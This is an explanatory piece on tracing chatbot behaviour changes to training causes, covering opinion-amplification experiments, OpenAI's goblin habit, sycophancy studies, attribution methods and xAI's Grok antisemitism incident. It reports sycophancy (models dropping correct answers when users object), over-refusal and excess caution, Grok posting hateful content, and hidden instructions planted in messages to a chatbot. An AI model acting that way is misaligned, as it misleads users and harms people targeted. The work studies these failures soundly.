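Corrections can also have downsides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*, the new model's safety documentation shows some trade-offs, although the model did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant at catching prohibited content. Some of the caution that annoyed users may have been useful.

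### An experiment with a known target

Outsiders rarely know how warm or cautious a commercial model was meant to be, so they can't measure how far it overshot. In their October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues set the target themselves. They chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States gave opposing answers, and made eleven training mixtures in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They did the same for groups that differed in education or religion. They used half the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and kept the other half for testing.

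The three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, had so far learned only general text prediction. All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning, and one ended there. The others added one or both of these methods, with the two in either order:

- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** is a form of preference training.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers earning more than the average reward of their group, in this study eight answers to the same question.

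The agreement score measures which group a model sides with. It ignores answers that match neither group:

agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

The amplification score measures how far the model went past the mixture in its training data. If Democratic answers made up more than half of the data, the amplification score is the agreement score minus the Democratic share. If they made up less than half, the subtraction is reversed.

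When 60 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, supervised fine-tuning gave the Llama model an agreement score of 0.72, equivalent to 72 Democratic and 28 Republican answers on 100 questions. The amplification score is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 points. When 40 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, the agreement score was 0.26, so the model went 14 points too far in the Republican direction.

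Liu and colleagues averaged the amplification score across the unbalanced mixtures for each of the 45 combinations of model, training path and type of group. On questions covered in training, 44 of the 45 averages were positive, meaning that the models' opinions moved further on average than the mixture would suggest. On other questions, only two averages were positive. Opinions on those questions still moved in the direction of the training data, but usually by less than the mixture would suggest.

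Part of the overshoot comes from scoring only the model's likeliest answer to each question. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 60 per cent probability on every question would score 100 per cent Democratic. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five paths but did not disappear. It also persisted when they added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the supervised fine-tuning data.

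The researchers then tried to undo the slant by retraining 11 Llama models, whose agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, on each mixture. With a second round of supervised fine-tuning, every model could reach an even balance with a mixture between 40 and 60 per cent. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most slanted ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. When DPO and then GRPO followed the first round, 4 of the 11 models did not reach an even balance with any final mixture.

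A slant that survives a correction is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted to keep it. The developer may have used balanced data with a method that barely moves an existing preference. A developer that uses mostly opposing answers risks overcorrecting, because supervised fine-tuning can exaggerate the imbalance in the new data too. If tone behaves like opinion, which the study didn't test, a model could go from too warm to too cold without the developer intending either.

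Corrected models were also easier to reverse. In the three-stage paths, some models started out Republican and were later trained to be Democratic. Training these on another 40 Republican examples reversed 83 per cent of their Democratic answers. For models that had leaned Republican throughout, training on 40 Democratic examples reversed only 25 per cent of their Republican answers. A developer could therefore correct a slant and see it return after a small, unrelated batch of training that happened to share the original slant.

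Student models picked up only a weak slant from ordinary task answers. Pairs of teacher models with opposite slants differed by an average of 62.8 points in agreement on the covered questions. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model.

The models may not have learned opinions at all. They answered multiple-choice questions by number, and when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mostly reversed too. The models seem to have learned partly to favour certain numbers, which would mean little for a chatbot that answers in sentences. The models were also small, and the students had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that training can overshoot a known target, but it can't show how far a large chatbot's politics would overshoot.

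### Overshoot, side effect or unpopular policy

When a deliberate change goes too far, the model's behaviour shifts in the direction the developer intended, usually most strongly in cases close to those the developer targeted. A policy that works as intended but that critics dislike also shifts behaviour in that direction, so telling the two apart also requires knowing how large a change the developer wanted and where it was meant to stop.

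| Evidence | Overshoot | Side effect | Unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Same as the aim | Often unrelated to the aim | Same as the aim |
| Where it appears | Strongest near the target, weaker on less similar requests | Sometimes far from the target | Within the limits the developer set |
| Size | Beyond the target | No target for this behaviour | About what the developer wanted |
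| Likely response to complaints | The developer reduces the excess but keeps the aim | The developer tries to remove it | The developer defends it |

Suppose a developer trains a model to be more cautious about weapons. Refusals rise by 30 points for requests to build weapons, 12 points for questions about archery and 1 point for questions about divorce. That pattern suggests the training overshot. If refusals had risen by 12 points for divorce and 1 point for archery, a side effect or a separate change would be more likely.

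Whether a behaviour is an intended change taken too far or a side effect can depend on how the developer described its aim. If the developer wanted a more supportive model, praise for a bad plan takes that aim too far. If it wanted only a more polite model, the same praise is a side effect, because a model can politely say that a plan is bad. An investigator should therefore quote the aim in the developer's own words.

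The Gemini case included both an overshoot and a disputed policy, and calling the whole episode "woke" conflates them. Raghavan disowned the historical images but defended showing a range of people when a user asks for footballers. Someone who objects to the varied footballers is objecting to Google's policy, so better training would not satisfy them.

*Blind Refusal* studies another disputed kind of refusal, in which a model won't help someone get around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. These requests do involve breaking rules, so refusing them isn't the same kind of mistake as refusing to discuss archery. The paper considers a refusal a failure when the rule doesn't deserve to be enforced, which is a moral argument about what the policy should be. The refusal is evidence of an overshoot only if the developer had already said that its model should help in such cases.

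Developers have a reason to describe an unpopular policy as an overshoot, because it is easier to admit that a change went too far than that it was a bad decision. The claim is easier to check if the developer set a target before release. If a company decided that its model should refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless requests, and the released model refused 15 per cent, the claim is credible. But if tests before release had already shown 15 per cent, the company knew about the excess and accepted it.

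## Tracing a change to its cause inside training

A developer can know that a change went too far without knowing which part of training caused it. OpenAI's goblin investigation, published in April 2026, shows how to look for the cause. The work was easier because it concerned a verbal habit rather than a moral value. Software can count the word "goblin" without the grader needed to measure flattery.

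### OpenAI's goblin investigation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began by counting verbal tics in the model's answers. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The timing suggested that the new model was the cause, but users might also have started to ask more about fantasy games.

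GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses lets us compare the two rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The rate of goblin mentions was therefore about 78 times as high with the Nerdy setting as without it. If goblins had simply become more popular in general, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across settings. But this is only a correlation, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about different things. The setting also adds a system prompt telling the model to use playful language, which OpenAI says partly explained the habit.

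The third step came closer to establishing a cause. OpenAI took responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task, which removes differences in topic. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it checked, but even 16 out of 21 would be fairly strong evidence, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 per cent of the time.

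This comparison revealed a pressure towards goblins, but not how much of the rise that pressure caused or why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt.

To find out, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. That suggests the habit spread from responses with the prompt to those without it, but anything else in the training run that favoured goblins could also have raised both rates. Equal proportional increases can also be very different in absolute size. If mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from 1 to 2 without it.

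Finally, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company described a loop in which a reward favours playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and the model is then trained further on its own answers. The search results fit this account, but a large dataset will contain almost any word, so comparing how often these words appeared with their rate in an older dataset would have given better evidence.

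None of these steps removed only the suspected cause. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that tested the effect of the setting, not of the reward that had already shaped the weights. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so if later models mention fewer goblins, outsiders won't know which change worked.

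OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. The evidence makes a good case that the reward contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

Outsiders can measure how much of the goblin habit remains in GPT-5.5's weights by running the same tasks in Codex with and without the instruction that suppresses it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction was public on GitHub before OpenAI explained it, and OpenAI has since published a command that starts Codex without it. This comparison doesn't show how the habit got into the weights.

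### Measuring each stage of training

A developer can save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one to see when a value changed. The Value Drifts study by Bhatia and colleagues provides a way to measure this.

For each topic, the researchers describe the model with a stance vector of three probabilities, for supporting, staying neutral and opposing. The model answers each of 50 questions five times, GPT-4o estimates the three probabilities for each answer, and the researchers average these estimates. For example, a model's vector for immigration might be (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) before a stage of training and (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) after it.

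- **Drift magnitude** is the change in each probability, here +0.15, −0.10 and −0.05. The three changes always add up to zero, apart from rounding.
- **Drift time** is the share of the stage that passes before a probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If support gets there at step 200 of 1,000, its drift time is 0.2.

Both measures have limits. Averaging over a topic can hide opposite shifts on different questions. Measured drift time depends on how often the researchers save a checkpoint. With checkpoints 500 steps apart in a run of about 6,000 steps, the 9 per cent measured for the small Llama model's shift to neutrality on immigration is close to the shortest time the study could detect, so the shift may have happened sooner.

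Bhatia and colleagues also classified the training data and found that 72.3 per cent of the conversations related to their topics were neutral. They examined 500 of the neutral ones more closely and found that 62 per cent were refusals, which they attribute to GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers. The Llama model's apparent balance on immigration may therefore come largely from an older model's refusals to answer.

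Their main finding is that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values, but some of their own results are exceptions. With a standard dataset, the preference training method SimPO raised support by 0.27 on climate change, 0.18 on immigration and 0.11 on abortion. The rise on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that supervised fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced in the small Llama model.

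The results also depend on the algorithm. Training on pairs of answers with opposite stances raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 with DPO, but left it unchanged with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The appendix lists identical drift magnitudes in every cell for the Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on synthetic tasks, so some of its figures need correcting.

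### Why rewards can still be to blame

Bhatia and colleagues started with models that had only learned to predict text, so the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, had the most left to change. An update to a released model may keep the earlier fine-tuning and add a new reward. That reward could cause most of the difference between the two versions even if it contributed little to the model's values as a whole. OpenAI could therefore be right to blame reward signals for both the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery, even if supervised fine-tuning sets most values.

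The same distinction matters when reading *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which reports three sets of sycophancy tests on checkpoints of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92 per cent of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

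The 92 per cent figure exaggerates what fine-tuning contributed, because it includes any sycophancy the model already had. It also depends on where the scale starts. On the test of agreement with users' opinions, Tülu 3 scored 84.8 after fine-tuning and 92.0 after preference training, and 84.8 is 92 per cent of 92.0. But a neutral model would score 50 on this test. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, which makes the share 83 per cent.

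Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a very different result with OLMo 3. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had a user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference training. On the most similar test by Yang and colleagues, the rate rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues' simulated user argued harder, with up to four escalating rebuttals, so the model may already have been giving way in most of the cases where it ever would.

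On this kind of test, both studies found that Tülu 3 gave way to objections somewhat less often after preference training. Blank and colleagues then replaced its preference data with pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. With this data, the model gave way more than twice as often. The type of training therefore predicts its effect poorly without details of the data.

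Ordinary preference data seem to favour agreement only in some circumstances. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three such datasets, people preferred slightly more validating answers on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A reward built from such data could make a model more flattering on some topics but not others.

There is also evidence that some sycophancy survives changes to the later stages. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce it by adjusting the reward. Stronger adjustments brought it back down to roughly its level after supervised fine-tuning, and the strongest also made the model less accurate.

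Finally, as with the cheating in *Countdown-Code*, a habit may show up in a later stage of training than the one in which it began. Someone who tested only GPT-5.5's checkpoints might blame its fine-tuning data for the goblins and miss the reward used to train its predecessors.

### Retraining without one ingredient

The most direct test of a suspected cause is an ablation, which means retraining the model without it and keeping everything else the same. Blank and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the labels on OLMo 3's pairs of Qwen answers. The trained model gave way to users 35 per cent of the time when the large model's answers were labelled as preferred, and 0.6 per cent of the time when the small model's were. The prompts and answers were identical, so the swapped labels must have caused the difference.

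Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used retraining to check a list of suspects. During preference training, OLMo 2 had become more willing to answer harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction. The researchers picked out 30,000 of the 378,341 preference pairs as likely causes:

| Change to the 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
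| Remove random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the suspected pairs | 2.9% |
| Reverse the labels on the suspected pairs | 1.7% |

The random removal is an important control, because training on less data can change a model's behaviour whichever examples are missing.

Developers can also remove part of a reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a preference for an animal can pass to a model through another model's scores. The researchers had two judges score each response and split the reward into a shared part and a part on which the judges differed:

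reward = c + α × s

Here c is the average of the two scores and s is half their difference. If the judges give 0.8 and 0.6, c is 0.7 and s is 0.1. Setting α to 1 gives the first judge's score of 0.8, and setting it to 0 gives the average of 0.7. With α at 0, the preference no longer passed to the model, even though s, which had carried it, made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. OpenAI could have similarly tested the Nerdy reward by adjusting it so that creature words no longer affected the score.

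Retraining requires the earlier checkpoint, the data and the original training settings, and it is expensive for a large model. It can also miss a cause when another cause produces the same behavior. If a reward and a set of reused answers both teach a model to say "goblin", removing only one of them may change very little.

Chance can also make it hard to trace a change to its cause. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word. Three runs that differed only in their random seeds produced the behaviour in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of tests. If a developer had trained once with a suspected reward and once without, a gap of 30 points could have come from chance. In an earlier, very similar experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded responses in three runs, and the behaviour fell by 35, 15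 and 30 points. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect in any run. The repeated runs and the control make this evidence much more convincing than a single comparison.

### Influence functions

A developer can't retrain a model once for every training example, but influence functions estimate how the model would change if an example counted slightly more or less. They rely on gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example would move the model's weights.

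In a hypothetical model with only two weights, training on example A would move the weights by (2, 1), and a move of (3, −1) would make the model more flattering. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The score is positive, so example A pushes the model towards flattery. Example B would move the weights by (−1, 2), which gives a score of −5, so it pushes the model away from flattery.

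Researchers often use this simplified form for language models, usually adding up the scores from several checkpoints. The full version also corrects for how the gradients change as the weights move. Xiao and Aranguri note that this correction takes a lot of computation and assumes convexity, roughly that the error being minimised has a single valley.

A long or unusual example can get a high score just because its gradient is large. In the two-weight model, a move of (20, 10) scores ten times as high as example A, although it points in the same direction. To test how much this matters, Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the nonsense word. This ranking identified the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate, and it matched or beat the best influence method in two of three runs. After Nautiyal adjusted for the fluency of the responses,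 the rankings of individual responses also changed from run to run.

Influence scores can also go out of date quickly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) compared them with retraining in very small models. The two agreed fairly well over 100 training steps, with agreement scores from 0.57 to 0.94, but not at 400 steps, where the score was −0.08. Rankings from runs with different random seeds had almost nothing in common. A commercial update is likely to involve far more than 400 steps, although larger models may behave differently.

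*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, treats influence scores as supporting evidence and uses retraining to test whether the training examples mattered. Chatbot investigators would benefit from doing the same.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers record the activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They can check that the vector affects behaviour by adding it to the activations, which should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it, which should weaken the trait. They can then look for training data that produces activations pointing in the same direction.

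Xiao and Aranguri used a related method to choose the 30,000 suspect pairs. Their vector came from the change in OLMo 2's behaviour, so they didn't need to name a trait beforehand. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method. The gradient method did better when they removed 3,000 pairs but worse when they removed 30,000.

When Blank and colleagues tried this on OLMo 3's sycophancy, removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had little effect. The cause was spread across so much of the data that 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of Qwen answers were enough to produce the full increase. Almost no individual pair looked suspicious. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer, so the kind of search that found OpenAI's goblins would have found nothing here.

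Yang and colleagues used a sycophancy vector to score the training data of their three models. Fine-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the models, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. They concluded that fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy overall. That does not show that fine-tuning has the larger effect. OLMo 3 was trained on 17 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, yet on the test used by Blank and colleagues, it became much more sycophantic during preference training.

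The vector may also measure more than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while drier, more factual text scored low. In open-ended answers, adding the vector raised sycophancy by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but only 0.8 in OLMo 3. The evidence that the vector measures sycophancy is therefore weaker for OLMo 3.

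A model can have such a direction long before anyone notices the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a sycophancy vector from a checkpoint 210 billion tokens into general training, in a series of checkpoints that ran to 15 trillion. Adding that vector to a preference-trained version of Olmo 3 made the model more sycophantic. Finding a sycophancy vector in a new model therefore doesn't show that the latest update created it. The investigator needs to measure how strongly the old and new models express the trait on the same prompts.

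### Comparing the internals of two models

Researchers using persona vectors have to choose a trait to look for, except in versions like the one Xiao and Aranguri used. In model diffing, they start with the old and new weights and try to find what differs between them. They break each model's activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as apologies or a particular subject. They then look for features that have appeared, disappeared or changed in strength.

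The old and new models differ in their weights, but the data used to find their features may differ too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate these two differences. Researchers begin with features from the old model and its usual data, then change the data, the model and finally both. This is the same idea as testing every combination of old and new prompts and weights. According to the review, comparisons may fail between models with different architectures, so diffing suits an update to one model better than a switch to a new generation.

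A narrow change is easy to miss among thousands of features that stayed the same. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Delta-Crosscoder* with a method that prioritizes whatever changed. They tested it on 10 sets of models with deliberately trained quirks, including false beliefs and emergent misalignment, and found the internal directions responsible. The models had only 1 to 9 billion parameters and the changes were known, so the task was easier than examining a commercial update.

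*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token across many texts, then lists the tokens whose scores changed most. It does not examine the models' internals. "Goblin" might have appeared near the top of such a list before anyone at OpenAI thought to count it. A change in values would be harder to spot this way, because a model can become more deferential without using any particular word more often.

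All of these comparisons describe what training changed. To find out which reward or dataset was responsible, the developer still has to retrain.

### What open checkpoints allow

Most companies that release a model's weights publish only the final version. Outsiders can test that version and study its internals, but they can't see when a trait appeared. OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 come with checkpoints from each stage of training, along with their post-training data and recipes. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models stage by stage, search the data and repeat one stage with a single change. This access let two independent groups study OLMo 3 and reach different conclusions, and it lets others check which test explains the disagreement.

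The public data still have gaps. Tülu 3 is built on a Llama model whose general training data are not public. For the reinforcement learning stages, developers release the prompts and rewards but not the responses the model wrote during training, so Yang and colleagues had no responses to score. OpenAI had such responses for its own models and needed them to compare goblin and non-goblin answers.

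The open models are also small, and results from them can't identify the cause of a particular change in ChatGPT or Claude. But the results can show investigators which explanations are plausible and what to ask the developer for. For example, the work of Blank and colleagues gives investigators a reason to ask which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, even if no single answer looks flattering.

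Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models generated much of the fine-tuning data in these open-model pipelines, and that those commercial models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears during supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from another company's reward signal, which outsiders cannot examine.

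## Checking a developer's explanation after an incident

When a chatbot misbehaves, the company that built it usually provides the main account of the cause. On July 8, 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Within four days, xAI published an explanation detailed enough for outsiders to check in part.

### Grok in July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend, xAI told Grok in its published system prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Reports differ on the date of the edit. The New York Times tested this prompt as the July 6 version, while *Users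 accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates the edit to Monday, July 7.

xAI said that at about 11 PM Pacific time that Monday, an update to software that runs before the bot answers added obsolete instructions to its prompt. The worst posts followed on July 8. Members of Congress later complained that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 PM. Those times fit its statement that the update was active for 16 hours, but they also mean that the bot kept posting for at least three hours after xAI noticed the problem.

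The company's explanation shifted during the week. On July 8, the Grok account said that user reports helped xAI to update the model "where training could be improved". The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Overnight on July 11, xAI blamed the code update and called it "independent of the underlying language model". But on July 12, Musk blamed the model, complaining of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He was discussing how hard it is to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", so he may not have meant the July 8 posts alone.

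xAI's phrase about the language model can mean two things. It may mean that nobody changed the weights that night, which could well be true. It may also mean that the weights had nothing to do with the posts, which is a much bigger claim and needs different evidence.

### Three readings of the same posts

xAI's own reading is that obsolete instructions caused the behaviour. *Groks instructies*, a repost of the full statement, lists them. They call Grok "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetic, and tell it to be extremely sceptical. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning tests with parts of the text removed, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines it blamed. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering,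 and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful threads.

The timing fits xAI's explanation, and so does the behaviour of Grok's private tab. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the tab stayed on after xAI froze the public account. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote the next day in *No Grok No* that, by all reports so far, only the public bot had gone wrong. If the tab and the public bot used the same weights, new weights can't be the whole cause. But the public bot also answered inside X threads, so the added instructions were not the only difference between the two.

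Other evidence fits xAI's explanation less well. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. The line may be older than that history, which began in May 2025, or xAI may have kept it in an unpublished file, so outsiders can't tell when Grok last ran with these instructions. xAI's word "deprecated" suggests that it once did. If Grok had used the same lines for weeks without praising Hitler, they weren't enough on their own to cause it.

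Some posts also went beyond echoing. Maginative describes a user who asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", condemned her for celebrating the deaths of children in a flood, and added an antisemitic remark about her surname. The name came from a troll account that had mocked the children, which might explain the condemnation, but nothing in the user's question invited the remark. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified". However, screenshots are imperfect evidence. Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions and that people select the worst replies to share.

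On the second reading, xAI deliberately made Grok less "politically correct" and the change went much too far. Musk had announced that aim, and the published edit predates the posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, published less than nine hours after the code update, already describes users complaining of a rightward tilt and cites an expert who blames the published edit. This suggests that the partisan answers, at least, began before the update. Mowshowitz also describes an answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood as an earlier stage of the episode. The timestamps on X make this easy to check, because the update can't have caused anything Grok posted before 11 PM on Monday.

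xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, which proves little, because a company in a hurry will delete anything that looks suspicious. By July 15 it had restored a similar permission. Mowshowitz doubted that the line alone could have produced such posts, and he was confident that it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He also relayed an observation that a larger prompt edit two days earlier had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results. As for intent, he argued that Musk would have stopped the antisemitic posts had he foreseen them. That would make them an overshoot at most, not a designed change.

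The first two readings overlap. Even if a software fault restored the obsolete instructions, somebody had once written them on purpose, and they prescribe much the same attitude as the new published lines. It would then be an accident that the instructions took effect when they did. xAI has not said who wrote them or what they were for.

The third reading is that the model was already disposed to comply. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. He said this before xAI disclosed the obsolete instructions, and was judging only the published line. CNN later got Grok 4 to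 produce antisemitic advice by asking for a white nationalist tone, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. But Grok 4 is the successor to the model that posted on July 8, so this result doesn't show that the earlier model was disposed to comply.

Separating these readings would require running the same X threads with and without the published edit, with and without the obsolete instructions, and on weights from before and after any retraining. xAI could have done this in July 2025 but has published no such results. The obsolete instructions probably helped trigger the worst posts, but the public evidence can't establish whether they would have done so in a different model or without xAI's deliberate edits.

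### A checklist for postmortems

The gaps in xAI's statement suggest six things to look for in any developer's account:

1. **A dated timeline.** It should include other recent changes, not only the one the developer blames. xAI gave the hour of the code update but did not explain what it had "improved" by July 4. The congressional letter asks about that update separately.
2. **A named change.** "A bad update" can't be tested, whereas a quoted instruction or a specific reward can.
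3. **A test that reverses the change.** The developer should undo the suspected cause and nothing else, then report how often the behaviour occurs with and without it.
4. **A rival cause ruled out.** The developer should name the most plausible alternative and give the evidence against it.
5. **Data others can check.** Prompts, sample answers and counts are all useful, and a count needs a total. A hundred repetitions in an hour would mean more if xAI had said how many replies Grok posted in that hour.
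6. **Admitted uncertainty.** Few investigations settle everything, so an account with no loose ends deserves extra questions.

The table applies the list to four accounts.

| | Grok's posts | GPT-4o's flattery | Goblins | Claude's infrastructure bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeline** | Hours for the update and shutdown; other edits left out | Days for the release, prompt edit and rollback | Mostly months and model launches | Days for each bug, with two dates for the third |
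| **Named change** | Instructions quoted, but not the code that added them | Thumbs reward named; other changes only outlined | Reward for the Nerdy personality | Three bugs, described in technical detail |
| **Reversal test** | Reported, without results | Rollback undid every change at once | Reward and creature words removed together; no separate results | Separate fixes; the third bug not reproduced on Sonnet 4 |
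| **Rival cause** | Model cleared without published evidence | Memory considered, not excluded | A general internet trend, judged unlikely because mentions clustered | Deliberate cuts in quality denied, without data |
| **Checkable data** | Instructions, but no rates or test answers | None | Percentages, but no underlying responses | Shares of requests affected; code that reproduces a fault |
| **Uncertainty** | None admitted | "Early assessment" | The habit "may have started earlier" | Effect on two models suspected, not confirmed |

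Anthropic's report does best, partly because its problem was easier to test. An engineer can switch a server setting back and see whether stray Thai characters disappear, but OpenAI could not remove one reward from GPT-4o without retraining it. Anthropic's report still dates the code change behind the third bug to August 25 in one passage and August 26 in another. xAI's statement is also inconsistent, because it quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in its list of added instructions. A minor slip like this doesn't undermine the explanation, but anyone repeating the experiment needs the exact text of the instructions.

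### Why a working fix doesn't prove the cause

Suppose Grok's hateful replies needed both the published edit and the obsolete instructions. In this invented example, the figures are hateful replies per 1,000:

| | Without obsolete instructions | With obsolete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without published edit** | 0 | 2 |
| **With published edit** | 1 | 40 |

Deleting the obsolete instructions cuts the rate from 40 to 1, but deleting the published edit instead would have cut it from 40 to 2. Either result alone would seem to prove that the deleted text was the cause, so a team that stops after its first success will blame whichever text it tried first.

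Developers also tend to apply several remedies at once. xAI deleted the added instructions, rebuilt the system around the bot, changed the published prompt and began to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Musk had also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 by the time the public account returned. The block alone could have stopped the posts, whatever had caused them. xAI said it had rerun the threads that triggered the bad replies, which is the right kind of test, but without the results nobody can tell which remedy stopped the posts.

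A fix can hide the cause of a problem. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that one of their systems sometimes dropped the most probable next word when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround that worked. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations running at different levels of precision, corrected it and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the method for finding the most probable words, which the workaround had masked for eight months. Anyone who took the workaround's success as evidence about the cause would have missed that fault.

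The return of a symptom does not prove that the first explanation was wrong, because a different cause can produce the same symptom. After the July 8 posts, Grok 4 also called itself "MechaHitler", but for a different reason. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the model had no surname, searched the web when users asked for one, and found the meme about its predecessor. xAI then instructed it not to rely on outside sources for questions about itself.

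Restoring the suspected cause is a more convincing test than removing it. If hateful replies repeatedly return with the three lines and disappear without them, coincidence is unlikely. A good explanation also predicts details that nobody used to construct it. If Grok was mostly echoing threads, it should have posted far more hate in hostile threads than in friendly ones, and an archive of its July 8 replies would show whether it did.

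### What companies choose to publish

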